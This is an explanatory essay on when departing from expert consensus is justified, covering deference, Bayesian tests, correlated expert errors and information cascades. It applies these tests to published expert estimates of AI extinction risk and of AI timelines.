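# When is it justified to depart from expert consensus? The proposed tests, and how claims about AI risk score on them

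## Deference, dissent and the dispute over epistemic modesty

Epistemic modesty is the policy of basing one's beliefs largely on the views of experts and peers rather than on one's own assessment of the arguments. Nearly everyone does this to some extent. Most people, for example, reasonably accept geologists' estimate of the Earth's age without checking it themselves. Deciding when to dissent is harder. To dissent is to hold a credence (a degree of belief, stated as a probability) far from that of the relevant experts while knowing what theirs is. Most dissenters turn out to be wrong, but some are right, and several writers have proposed ways to identify them in advance.

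For years doctors told Jill Viles that she did not have Emery-Dreifuss muscular dystrophy, a rare muscle-wasting disease, or partial lipodystrophy, an even rarer condition in which parts of the body lose fat. She had both, as the journalist David Epstein recounts, and she did much of the work to discover this herself. In an interview, FloTrack's *You Were Wrong Priscilla Lopes-Schliep Is Clean*, Epstein said that the case had made him reconsider the stories of patients whom doctors dismiss, but also that "in most cases the doctor will be right". Before the diagnosis, a patient in Viles's position has no easy way to tell whether she is one of the exceptions, because patients who are mistaken may have read just as much and feel just as sure.

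### Why agreement among experts is evidence

Expert consensus is agreement on a specific question among a large majority of the people with the relevant specialist knowledge. It counts as evidence partly because specialists have seen more cases and read more of the literature, and have usually met the objection that a newcomer finds decisive. For example, labour economists already know the argument that a minimum wage should destroy jobs, which a student may have only just learned.

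The rest of the explanation is that when many people judge the same thing and their mistakes are at least partly independent, the mistakes tend to cancel. The Marquis de Condorcet gave this idea an exact form in 1785. Suppose that each member of a group answers a yes-or-no question, has a 60% chance of being right, and errs independently of the others. The majority of a group of 11 is then right about 75% of the time, and the majority of a group of 101 about 98%. The survey *Jury theorems* distinguishes two conclusions, that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones and that the reliability of a huge group approaches certainty. Both require members to do better than chance. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of a large group is almost surely wrong.

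Both also require independent opinions, but experts learn from the same textbooks and from one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe the independence premise as "notoriously violated" and prove a weaker theorem without it, in which large groups are fallible but still more reliable than small ones. For numerical estimates, the average of 100 independent estimates has a typical error one tenth the size of an individual's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.25, the average still has about half the individual error, which is what four independent estimates would achieve. A consensus of thousands may therefore be only as reliable as a handful of independent opinions, which is still more reliable than a single opinion.

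### Lewis's case for strong modesty

How far a dissenter should defer to others is disputed. Gregory Lewis, a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, gave a very demanding answer in 2017. Writing for the effective altruism community, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good, he argued that on virtually every question people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one other equally competent person.

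His main argument rests on symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. They have told each other all their reasons, and Adam still thinks it 80% likely that a certain tree is an oak, while Beatrice says 40%. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%, since he has no reason to favour either of them, and over thousands of such trees he would make smaller errors by averaging their estimates than by always siding with one person. Adam knows as much as the outsider does about how reliable the two of them are, so he should also say 60%. He should not go back above 60% because he finds the shape of the leaves persuasive, since his 80% already reflected the leaves and he would be counting them twice.

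A layperson has more reason to defer to experts than to peers. Lewis compared the layperson's judgement to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock. Someone who has read the clock learns almost nothing from the sundial. His working rule is to find the group best placed to answer the question and believe what its members converge on, or, if they do not converge, to hold no answer with much confidence. Months of private study change little. If a field is split into two camps, an outsider would barely change his view on hearing that one more well-read amateur had joined one of them, and the amateur should not give his own opinion extra weight because it is his.

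Lewis accepted that this policy gives the wrong answer whenever a maverick is right, and that it responds slowly to moral changes such as the rejection of slavery. But he argued that mavericks are wrong more often than right, so a person who always sides with the experts does better overall. He offered no count of cases to support this, though most people who have read much crank literature would agree that mavericks are usually wrong.

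*Epistemic modesty*, a 2017 blog post, reaches the symmetry argument independently and then describes two difficulties in limiting it. If disagreement with one equally competent stranger can lower a person's confidence in a belief from 80% to 50%, the opinions of billions of people should outweigh anyone's own reasoning. And a person who lowers her confidence because her reasoning may be flawed must then accept that the correction may be flawed too, with no obvious place to stop.

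Philosophers have raised a related objection: most of them do not accept strong modesty, so a strongly modest person should apparently give it up. Lewis replied by exempting modesty from its own rule, and admitted that the exemption was inelegant. In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen (2026) examines a similar exemption proposed by the philosopher Adam Elga, and doubts that it fits the reasons for being modest. Anyone fully confident in the exempted principle would have to explain how she found a deep truth about rationality that so many other philosophers missed. Christensen thinks a person can rationally go on believing modestly while doubting that modesty is the correct theory. This is a real puzzle for epistemologists, but it gives a patient little reason to think that ignoring her doctors would make her more accurate. Some degree of modesty is also very hard to resist. In one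 example that Christensen discusses, a man who does a calculation and then learns that the air in the room is too thin for clear thinking should trust his answer less, however clear-headed he feels.

### Yudkowsky's alternative

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the opposing case the same year in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. One of his examples is his wife's severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. A light box, the standard treatment, had not helped her, but a winter stay in Chile had. He could find no study of much brighter indoor lighting. A modest person might infer that doctors would already recommend it if it worked. Yudkowsky instead spent about $600 to put up 130 LED bulbs, and two winters later he reported that the disorder no longer crippled her.

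In *Living in an Inadequate World* (2017), a chapter of the book, he explains the policy behind this. He advises people to decide case by case whether to trust themselves over a particular institution on a particular question, check the result whenever they can, place bets, and adjust sharply when they win or lose. His own results were mixed. When a girlfriend had what proved to be her first migraine, he feared brain damage, and the emergency-room staff were right to stay calm. Later, after a dermatologist had diagnosed eczema and prescribed a steroid cream, he got rid of his dandruff with an antifungal shampoo he found online. He once bet $25 at even odds that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, when they had already searched 90% of the range where it could be, and he lost. He concluded that doctors' competence, compared with what he could work out by searching, varies so much that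 he should trust neither them nor himself without checking.

Even under this policy, Yudkowsky expects a typical person to improve substantially on civilization's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, each time after years of work. About once a year, she might combine other contrarians' ideas into a better solution to a problem of her own. Far more often, she will choose between experts who disagree, as he did when he sided with the economists who thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. This is hardly dissent from consensus, since prominent economists shared his view. He also warns against being so cynical that one sees dysfunction everywhere, because a test that always gives the same result provides no information.

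A later trial offers an outside check on Yudkowsky's light bulbs. *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder* (Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned patients to four weeks of either a very bright room at home for at least six hours a day or a standard light box for 30 minutes a day. All 62 patients who started were still available at the end. Symptoms improved considerably in both groups, and by similar amounts. Within the bright-room group, more light was associated with more improvement in an exploratory analysis. The idea Yudkowsky could not find in the literature was therefore sensible, and on average it worked about as well as standard care. But the trial had no untreated group, and an average over all patients doesn't show whether bright rooms help people for whom a light box has failed, which was the question he faced.

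His main argument against modesty is about which evidence a person may use. Suppose, as he does for illustration, that a third of the times people believe they are awake, they are dreaming. Someone who could use only her belief that she is awake would have to put the probability that she is awake at 67%. This is absurd, because a waking person has plenty of other evidence, and a dreamer's failure to use such evidence does not stop the waking person from using it. In the same way, the fact that cranks also think they reason well does not oblige a careful reasoner to rate herself as a crank.

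The argument counts against any form of modesty that treats all confident dissenters alike. A review of the book, also titled *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), loosely summarizes modesty as reluctance to believe that one knows better than the average person, and Yudkowsky is persuasive against that position. Lewis, however, weighted people by their competence, and he put the probability that God exists at about 10%, far below what a headcount of humanity would suggest. The remaining disagreement between the two men is largely about an empirical question, whether people can tell in advance when they belong to the minority of dissenters who are right. Lewis had looked at people with a reputation for correct contrarianism and judged that their bold guesses did better than chance but were still wrong more often than not.

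### Deference as a presumption

The economist Bryan Caplan takes a middle position in *Trust the Experts*. He thinks it reasonable to presume that experts know more than other people unless evidence shows otherwise. He has never reviewed the research on smoking and cancer, and believes in the link because scientists do. But he thinks people can reasonably trust a field less if they examine it and find its evidence or objectivity weaker than they expected.

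Most people probably hold something like this view, and it is hard to fault as a principle. The difficulty is in judging whether a particular consensus deserves less weight than usual. Caplan's own example is climate change, and the support he cites is a fellow economist's impressions of a conference on global warming. A sceptical visitor could form such impressions of a sound field almost as easily as of an unsound one. If evidence this weak is enough to set aside the presumption in favour of experts, almost anyone can do so. Its defenders therefore need some way of saying how much a given defect should count.

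### What a test has to do

A test here is a feature of a dissent used to judge whether the dissenter or the experts are right. Correct dissenters must pass it more often than mistaken ones, and people must be able to apply it before they know the answer. Feeling certain fails the first requirement because cranks feel certain too. Vindication by later research meets the first requirement perfectly but fails the second because it comes only once the answer is known.

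Bayes's rule gives the strength of a test in a single number:

odds after the test = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the dissenter is right before anyone applies the test. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that 1 in 20 dissenters of a certain kind is right, so the prior odds are 1 to 19, and that 60% of the correct ones pass some test while 15% of the mistaken ones do. The likelihood ratio for passing is 60 divided by 15, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives odds of 4 to 19 that a dissenter who passes is right, a probability of about 17%. In a group of 2,000 such dissenters, 60 of the 100 who are right would pass, as would 285 of the 1,900 who are wrong, so about 17% of the 345 who pass would be right. For a dissenter who fails the test, the probability of being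 right drops from 5% to a little over 2%.

So a fairly good test can more than triple a dissenter's chances of being right and still leave the experts much more likely to be right. The ratio would have to be 19 to make the two sides equally likely. Lewis in effect holds that the prior odds are long and that the ratios available to an ordinary dissenter are close to 1, while Yudkowsky thinks that some of them are large. The figures in the example are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Nobody keeps a full record of dissents, and historians remember the vindicated ones much better than the rest, which makes any test derived from famous cases look more reliable than it is.

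### Four claims about AI risk

Deference is difficult in disputes about the dangers of AI because well-known specialists hold views that cannot all be true. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* calls it reasonable to defer to people one respects or regards as experts, especially for someone who has not yet spent much time on the arguments, but a newcomer still has to choose among those experts. Four claims cover most of the range of their views.

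| Name | Claim |
|---|---|
| Serious-risk claim | Advanced AI carries at least a few per cent chance of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. |
| Near-certain-doom claim | Superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would almost surely kill everyone. |
| Short-timelines claim | AI able to do nearly all intellectual work will probably exist by the early 2030s. |
| Negligible-risk claim | The chance of extinction from AI is too small to deserve attention. |

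The philosopher Toby Ord holds the serious-risk claim. In *The Precipice* (2020) he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at about one in ten. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for near-certain doom in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky is also a leading writer on when to distrust experts, so the tests can be applied to his own dissent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), holds the short-timelines claim. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, represents the negligible-risk claim. He has long dismissed warnings that AI threatens human existence. The short-timelines claim is compatible with any of the other three. Anyone who accepts near-certain doom, and thinks companies have a fair chance of building superintelligence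 with methods like today's, must also accept the serious-risk claim.

A dissenter who wants to apply the tests first has to separate what she thinks herself from what she believes after counting other people's opinions. She can then ask whether the experts have examined the question, and whether any expert community is responsible for answering it. If they have examined it, she has to explain specifically where they went wrong, a requirement strengthened by the philosopher Bryan Frances's argument against rejecting consensus. She can ask who would gain by correcting that error, and whether the field gets fast and checkable feedback on its mistakes. She can measure how much of the field her dissent rejects and weigh her own record of being right when she disagreed with experts. Finally, she can try to predict where expert opinion will move, in the spirit of Nick Beckstead's rule that one should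 believe what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had one's evidence.

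## Separating what you think yourself from what you believe all things considered

Suppose that specialists put the chance that a new drug damages the liver at 10%, and two outsiders both put it at 22%. One has read the trials and would say 25% if she had never heard what the specialists think. The other would say 70%, and came down to 22% only because the specialists disagree with him. The two hold the same belief, but he disagrees much more with the specialists' reasoning and has far more to explain. Nobody can tell how much someone disagrees with the experts until that person separates their own reading of the evidence from the adjustment they made for other people's views.

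An independent impression is what a person would believe from the evidence and arguments if she ignored whether other people agree. An all-things-considered belief is what she believes after also counting their opinions as evidence.

Your impression should take account of the experts' reasons, but not of the fact that they hold their view. Suppose a student thinks that a minimum wage must destroy jobs. He may then learn that an employer with few local rivals can pay workers less than they are worth to it, so a minimum wage need not destroy jobs. If he finds this argument good, his impression should change. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) cites a poll in which 38 American economists split fairly evenly on whether the minimum wage reduces employment among low-skilled workers. If the student hears of this split, it should affect only his all-things-considered belief. An impression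 can come from years of study and can draw on statistics about similar cases.

In April 2008 Rolf Nelson, a commenter on the group blog Overcoming Bias, complained that there was no accepted term for the opinions people hold before they factor in the opinions of others. Hal Finney put the problem to the blog's readers the same day in *Naming beliefs* (2008). He thought such opinions were arguably more helpful to know, even for people who follow the majority. According to the encyclopedia entry *Independent impression*, Yudkowsky suggested that name. Few people used the idea until 2017, when the researcher Katja Grace wrote several posts about it. Lewis arrived at it separately that year, contrasting "credence by my lights" with "credence all things considered".

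In a 2021 post, Michael Aird restated the definitions and described his habit of saying whether he was reporting his own impression or his all-things-considered belief. His own impression was that a permanent dystopia might well be more likely than human extinction. Few others who had thought hard about such risks seemed to agree, so he moved his all-things-considered belief towards the more common view and used that belief to guide his career.

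### Combining an impression with the experts' view

The man whose impression is 70% has to combine it with the specialists' 10%. Suppose he gives their view a weight of 0.8 and his own a weight of 0.2. The simplest method is to average the probabilities:

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22%

He can also average the log-odds, which are the natural logarithms of the odds. A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, or log-odds of 0.85, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or log-odds of −2.20. Their weighted average is −1.59, which converts back to odds of about 0.2 to 1, a probability of 17%.

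The difference is small here, but it grows as the experts become surer. The table keeps his impression at 70% and the weights unchanged.

| Experts' probability | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 17% |
| 1% | 15% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 0.5% |

When he averages probabilities, a fall from 1% to 0.1% hardly matters because it is less than one percentage point. On the log-odds scale the same fall is large, because the odds become ten times longer. Averaging probabilities also sets a floor, since a weight of 0.2 on 70% keeps the answer at 14% or more, however low the experts' estimate is.

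The right rule depends on why he thinks he and the specialists disagree. If he believes there is an 80% chance that the specialists have read the evidence correctly and a 20% chance that he has, he should average the probabilities. If he thinks both sides have read the same evidence with some error, averaging log-odds is more natural, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. Averaging log-odds also gives the same answer whether he updates on new evidence before or after averaging. Suppose everyone learns of a result that is four times as likely if the drug is harmful as if it is safe. Averaging the probabilities before updating gives 53%, while averaging them afterwards gives 43%. Averaging log-odds gives 45% in either order.

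Both rules assume that the two sides have seen much the same evidence. If he alone knew of that result, he should not average the two views. He should start from the specialists' 10% and adjust it for the result, which would raise it to 31%. But Lewis warns that most people who think they have such private evidence are mistaken. The experts may already know about it and consider it too weak to discuss, or it may be irrelevant.

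The weight should reflect how reliable each side is on questions of this kind. When two estimates have independent errors and neither is biased, the best weights are inversely proportional to their average squared errors. A weight of 0.8 on the experts is therefore right if their typical error is half the dissenter's. Few people know these figures, and Grace (2017), in *Impression track records*, suggests getting them by scoring people's impressions rather than their beliefs, because the scores are meant to show how much weight each source deserves. Someone who always defers to a brilliant colleague will have an excellent record of beliefs, but it can't be used to assess her own judgement.

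### Experts who make the same mistakes

The right weight also depends on how many separate opinions a consensus contains. Suppose that n experts are equally reliable, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The average squared error of the group's mean estimate is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single expert. For m experts with unrelated errors it would be 1/m times. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts to which the group is equivalent:

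effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.3, 100 experts count as about 3.3 independent experts (100 divided by 30.7). Ten count as 2.7, and a million still count as only 3.3, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation.

This can justify giving one's own impression much more weight than the number of experts would imply. A dissenter who is as reliable as any one of the 100 experts, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, should give the experts a combined weight of 3.3/4.3, or about 0.77, and her own impression 0.23. If the experts' errors were independent of one another, her own impression would get only 0.01.

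Both conditions are hard to meet. If each expert's typical error is half hers, their combined weight rises to 0.93. If she learned the subject from their textbooks, so that her errors correlate with theirs as much as theirs do with one another, she is the 101st member of the group and deserves a weight of 1/101. An outsider who accuses a field of groupthink therefore has to show that she does not share its sources. Even then, the formula gives her no more weight than any other equally competent and independent outsider.

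Unanimity doesn't show that r, the correlation between errors, is high either. Astronomers who agree that the Earth orbits the Sun may agree because they are all correct. Correlated errors reduce how much additional experts add to the evidence, but they don't make a consensus worse than one of its members. Lewis made this kind of adjustment himself when he put the probability that God exists at about 10%. He mostly discounted the number of believers because they had not formed the belief independently.

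### Double counting and information cascades

Experts who have worked separately can still lose their independence when they talk to each other. Gertler (2018), in *EA Concepts*, gives the example of two equally good weather forecasters, Aaron and Max. Aaron's impression is that there is a 60% chance of rain, and Max's is 80%. Aaron speaks first. Max averages the two figures and says he believes 70%. Aaron then averages 60% and 70% to get 65%. He has counted his own impression twice, because Max's 70% was already half based on it. If Max had reported his impression of 80% instead, both would have ended at 70%.

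The distortion spreads as more people join. In an example from Lewis, Adam's impression is 80% and Beatrice's is 40%, and she announces the average, 60%. Charlie, whose own impression is 40%, averages it with Adam's 80% and Beatrice's announced 60%, and also reaches 60%. The average of the three impressions is 53%. Charlie has counted Adam's impression one and a half times and Beatrice's half a time, and he can't correct for this unless he knows how she reached her figure.

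When people speak in turn, information can stop accumulating, which economists call an information cascade. Suppose a patient has one of two diseases, and each doctor who examines her has a two-thirds chance of forming the right impression. Each reads the earlier diagnoses before adding his own, and follows his own impression if the evidence is tied. If the first two doctors write down the same disease, a third who privately favours the other is outvoted two to one and sensibly writes what they wrote. Every later doctor does the same, so none of these entries adds information. If the first two disagree, their opinions cancel and the next pair starts again. The first two are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Agreement on the right disease is therefore four times as likely as agreement on the wrong one, and about one in five long files ends in agreement on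 the wrong disease.

Each doctor in this example acts reasonably, since one who joins the cascade is right 80% of the time, against 67% if he relied on himself. But if 21 doctors had each recorded their own impression, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, and they could all then have adopted the majority's view. This is why Lewis thinks it is usually more helpful to publish the impression and keep the adjusted belief mostly for private use, even though he thinks people should nearly always defer. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own view of macroeconomics while admitting that there is no objective reason to favour it over Paul Krugman's.

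Daoust argues in *Should Agents Be Immodest?* that fallible people working together may rationally keep using their own standards of reasoning while believing that a better one is available, even though this seems incoherent. In Daoust's example, 99 jurors hear the same evidence, never confer, and judge it by different standards. If they are equally reliable, do better than chance and err independently, then by Condorcet's result the majority is more reliable than any one of them. But the majority is reliable only because the jurors keep using their own, less reliable standards. Real jurors who hear the same misleading witness will not err independently, but Daoust's conclusion requires only that the majority do better than its members.

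A commenter on Lewis's post described an unpublished simulation in which people announce blended opinions instead. They guess a cow's weight one after another, and each announces a weighted average of the crowd's mean so far and her own noisy observation. The more weight everyone gave the crowd's mean, the more slowly that mean approached the cow's true weight. Individual guesses were most accurate when everyone gave the crowd's mean a weight of about 78%, except perhaps over very long runs. When everyone gave it less weight than that, any one member could do better by repeating the mean, so each had a reason to defer more than was good for the group.

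The commenter warned that the results depend on the model's assumptions. The slowing follows from the set-up, because at 78% deference each new observation moves the crowd's mean only 22% as far as it would if the guesser reported it without deferring. The 78% figure has no such independent support.

### Whether people can keep the two apart

In 2009, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk recommended that people state their impressions and beliefs separately. The economist Robin Hanson liked the idea but doubted that the line between the two was sharp. He asked which category applies when someone has just looked something up in an encyclopedia, or vaguely remembers doing so long ago. The problem is general, since almost everything anyone knows about drug trials, for example, came from other people. A person who has heard for years that experts reject an idea may also have absorbed their attitude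 without noticing.

A commenter on Gertler's post pointed towards a reply. Nearly all information comes from outside, so an impression should leave out only other people's beliefs. Someone judging whether a drug is harmful can take the trial data on trust and leave out only the specialists' verdict. To check whether that verdict has influenced her estimate anyway, she can ask how much the estimate would change if she learned that the specialists had all changed their minds without giving a new reason, since any such change would come from deference.

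Her answer will be a guess, but even a partial separation helps. If Max had removed only half of Aaron's influence and reported 75%, Aaron would have ended at 67.5%, halfway to the correct figure. The most reliable method is to write down an estimate before looking up anyone else's. Most dissenters can no longer do this, because they knew what the experts thought before they started to disagree.

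### Published probabilities of AI catastrophe

People who publish a "p(doom)", their probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, rarely say whether it is an impression or a belief. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, is an exception. In a 2024 Q&A with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, he said he actually thought the risk was above 50%, but did not say so because other people thought it was lower. After taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he arrived at 10 to 20%.

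Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave only Hinton's lower range, alongside three other estimates: over 10% for human extinction within a decade, from Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic; as much as 20%, from Elon Musk; and a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hinton's lower range already takes other people's opinions into account, and his own impression would stand well apart from the other estimates. A reader who sees only the lower range could easily mistake the four figures for independent estimates that agree. The figures also describe different events, since things can go very badly without everyone dying. It is unknown whether the other three men adjusted their figures towards anyone else's.

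Even people who report two figures may not be separating the same things. Before *My P(doom) is 17.42%, here's why*, its author had calculated an "inside view" of about 37.5% from the probabilities of 11 claims, and an all-things-considered figure of 3.38%. The second figure lowers the odds by a factor of about 17. He made this adjustment to allow for biases and for factors missing from his model, so the lower figure does not measure how far he deferred to other people.

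*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complains that many people in Silicon Valley trade these numbers "a bit like baseball cards". This is an impression of a social scene and doesn't measure copying. Where people do copy, the count falls sharply. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* discusses people who take their view of the risk partly from Yudkowsky. If a hundred of them repeated his figure, r would be 1 and they would count as one person. Surveys that ask researchers separately make direct copying harder, but respondents may still have read the same few authors.

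Estimates can also share errors when forecasters haven't copied each other. Several forecasters who hold the short-timelines claim might extrapolate the same trend in AI performance, and if that trend is misleading, their estimates will all share the error.

The distinction matters least for the serious-risk claim. Hinton's two figures both support it, since they are above a few per cent. The near-certain-doom and negligible-risk claims are more sensitive, because a little deference can move a belief outside the range they require. LeCun has put the chance of catastrophe below 0.01%. If that is his impression, and he gave a weight of just 0.1 to a colleague who says 50%, averaging probabilities would move him to 5%, which is enough for the serious-risk claim. Someone whose impression is that doom is 99% likely, and who gave the same weight to people who say 10%, would move to 90%. Averaging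 log-odds instead would put LeCun at about 0.03% and the other person at about 98%. Anyone who holds either extreme as an all-things-considered belief needs a good argument for pooling in log-odds, or a reason to give the people who disagree almost no weight.

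## Checking whether the experts have examined the question

The man who thought a drug 70% likely to damage the liver gave the specialists' estimate of 10% a weight of 0.8 because he assumed they had studied the trials. Suppose he learns that none of them had, and that they had judged the drug by its resemblance to older ones, which an outsider could have done nearly as well. If he cuts their weight to 0.5, his weighted average of the two estimates rises from 22% to 40%.

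Agreement among experts who have not examined the question is an unconsidered consensus. It is still some evidence, because specialists tend to guess better than other people about matters close to their work. A dissenter who discovers that a consensus is unconsidered learns nothing new about the drug. The discovery only moves him back towards his own impression, which may have been poor.

### Finding what experts think on the exact question

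A statement by an official body is the obvious place to look, but it can hide disagreement. In 1956 a panel of geneticists advising the US National Academy of Sciences published an agreed position on how many mutations a given dose of radiation would probably cause. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén recounts in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that the panel kept quiet about how much its members disagreed about the uncertainty and the method of calculation, apparently because it feared losing its authority.

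Counting published papers is a way to measure consensus without relying on a committee. The main example in Dellsén's *Consensus versus Unanimity* is a well-known count of climate-science abstracts. Of the abstracts that took a position, 97.1% accepted that human activity is warming the planet, but about two-thirds of all the abstracts took no position. The researchers who wrote those may have thought the point too obvious to state, or may never have considered it, and the count doesn't show which.

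Experts answer a question directly in a poll, but people easily mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another. The American economists who split evenly on whether a minimum wage reduces employment among low-skilled workers were much more favourable when asked in the same poll whether raising it would be good policy. Someone who cites the poll for "what economists think about the minimum wage" could be citing either result.

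Reports on AI risk make this mistake in both directions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business continued as usual. But the study's examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a bad hurricane can cost that much. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites the 10% figure just after Geoffrey Hinton's 10% chance that AI kills everyone. The article gives the study's definition, but a reader who remembers only the headline and the number will misunderstand what the experts said.

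O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and 3% named existential risk. Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) mistakenly treats this as the share who worry about it at all. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, avoids the error by pointing out that a person can take an extreme risk seriously while other problems come first in daily life.

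### Signs of a considered consensus

The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, asks when knowledge is the best explanation of an agreement, as opposed to luck, bias or a common interest. He sets three conditions:

- **Shared standards.** Researchers mean the same thing by their terms and share basic background assumptions.
- **Converging evidence.** Several different techniques and methods appear to support the conclusion.
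- **Social diversity.** People who differ in relevant ways, such as in their politics or in who employs them, all accept it.

To show why he wants the third condition, Miller imagines that epidemiology, animal studies and cell studies all find that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but that tobacco companies paid for every study. The evidence would converge, but the conclusion could well be false. Jacob Stegenga, another philosopher, replies that stricter methods of assessing evidence can remove such bias without social diversity, and that too much diversity makes it harder to hold everyone to the same method. Stegenga may be right about what makes a consensus sound, but Miller's condition is easier for a layperson to check, because finding out who paid for a study is much easier than finding out whether its authors assessed the evidence rigorously.

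In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022), Peter Vickers argues that later science will not overturn a claim if the relevant scientists form a large, international and diverse community and at least 95% of them would state the claim as fact without hedging. He thinks such a community would not agree so firmly unless the evidence were overwhelming, so an outsider need not weigh the evidence. The threshold is demanding, and a claim that misses it may still be true. It also suits statements of fact better than probabilities. If all the scientists put the risk of a disaster at 5%, they agree on the probability, but none of them is stating as fact that the disaster will or won't happen.

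Dellsén argues that for many theories, unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than a consensus with some dissent, because groupthink would produce unanimity. In the early twentieth century, several French physicists reported observing N-rays, a form of radiation that does not exist, after the eminent René Blondlot claimed to have discovered it. People are much less likely to conform to a majority once anyone dissents.

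A rough calculation with invented figures shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that an overwhelming majority of specialists accepts a theory, and a layperson thinks there is a 20% chance that most of them merely followed the others. If they did, she expects unanimity 90% of the time. If they judged for themselves, she expects it only 20% of the time, since a few would err or remain unsure. Unanimity then raises the probability of groupthink to 53%, while slight dissent lowers it to 3%. If a groupthink consensus is right 70% of the time and an independent one 99% of the time, the theory is 84% likely to be true when nobody dissents and 98% likely when a few people do. The calculation ignores the dissenters' own judgement as evidence, which matters little when there are few dissenters but a lot when there are many.

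This conflicts with Aviezer Tucker, who counts an agreement as a consensus only if no expert dissents. Agreement of 96% and agreement of 100% both meet Vickers's threshold. Dellsén limits his argument to theories on which scientists could plausibly be mistaken, so it doesn't support dismissing the unanimous belief that the Earth is round as groupthink. The argument is also awkward for dissenters in general, because a few visible dissenters can make the consensus they reject more credible.

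Dellsén's other argument concerns disagreement about neighbouring theories. Sceptics of climate science often point out that its practitioners disagree about whether warming recently paused. He thinks such disputes can make the points of agreement more trustworthy, because a field that accepts unjustified theories presumably agrees too easily, and would have agreed about the pause as well. In symbols, disagreement elsewhere strengthens the case that a consensus theory T is justified exactly when

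P(disagreement elsewhere | consensus on T, T justified) > P(disagreement elsewhere | consensus on T, T not justified)

The inequality is plausible for a field with shared standards. But researchers might disagree about every nearby question because they share no standard for settling disputes, and then they would fail Miller's first condition. An outsider should therefore check whether the specialists at least agree on what evidence would decide their open questions.

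A consensus can meet all these conditions even if not every expert has examined the question. Miller cites the historian John Beatty's point that an agreement may show only that researchers trust one another's results. This is usually harmless, since nobody can repeat every experiment, but it means that far more people can agree with a result than have checked it.

### When an informed minority is right

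When a few experts have examined a question and most have not, a vote favours the people who know least. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy (2017) proposed a way to detect this, called the "surprisingly popular" method. Each person answers the question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

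One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Suppose that 65% of people say yes and expect 80% of the others to agree. The other 35% say no, but they know that Philadelphia is the famous city and expect 75% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is

0.65 × 80% + 0.35 × 75% = about 78%

Only 65% actually say yes, so "no" gets 35% of the votes against a predicted 22%, which makes it surprisingly popular. The method works here because people who know the answer also know why others get it wrong, while those who are wrong don't know there is a better-informed view. The method made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote in the paper's tests, which included state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks.

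Asking specialists for such predictions could be very informative about a consensus. If 30% of them privately doubted a theory and everyone expected the figure to be 10%, a dissenter would have good reason to look further. A small gap is much weaker evidence. If 6% of people think the Moon landings were faked and the public expects 4%, the method selects the hoax as the correct answer. The mathematical guarantee assumes that people reason and predict almost perfectly, and real predictions are too inaccurate for a gap of two percentage points to matter. The method also can't help if nobody has the relevant knowledge.

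### Telling a quick rejection from a failure to look

Physicists don't inspect each new perpetual-motion machine. Its inventor can truthfully say that they never looked at his design, but they have excellent reasons to reject it unseen, since it would violate the conservation of energy. Cranks make the same complaint as neglected pioneers, so the complaint alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A dissenter needs evidence of other kinds:

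- **A general argument that covers the case.** The physicists can name the law that the machine would break. The dissenter should look for an equivalent and check whether it really applies to his claim.
- **A reply to the best version of the idea.** One careful rebuttal by a specialist can justify a thousand colleagues in moving on. Replies that address only a popular caricature suggest that nobody has done the work.
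- **The views of the experts who looked hardest.** If they agree with their colleagues, the consensus probably survives examination. If they disagree, they may know more, but people who already believe in homeopathy are also more likely to spend years studying it.
- **The date of the examination.** Experts may have rejected an idea carefully before the main evidence for it existed.
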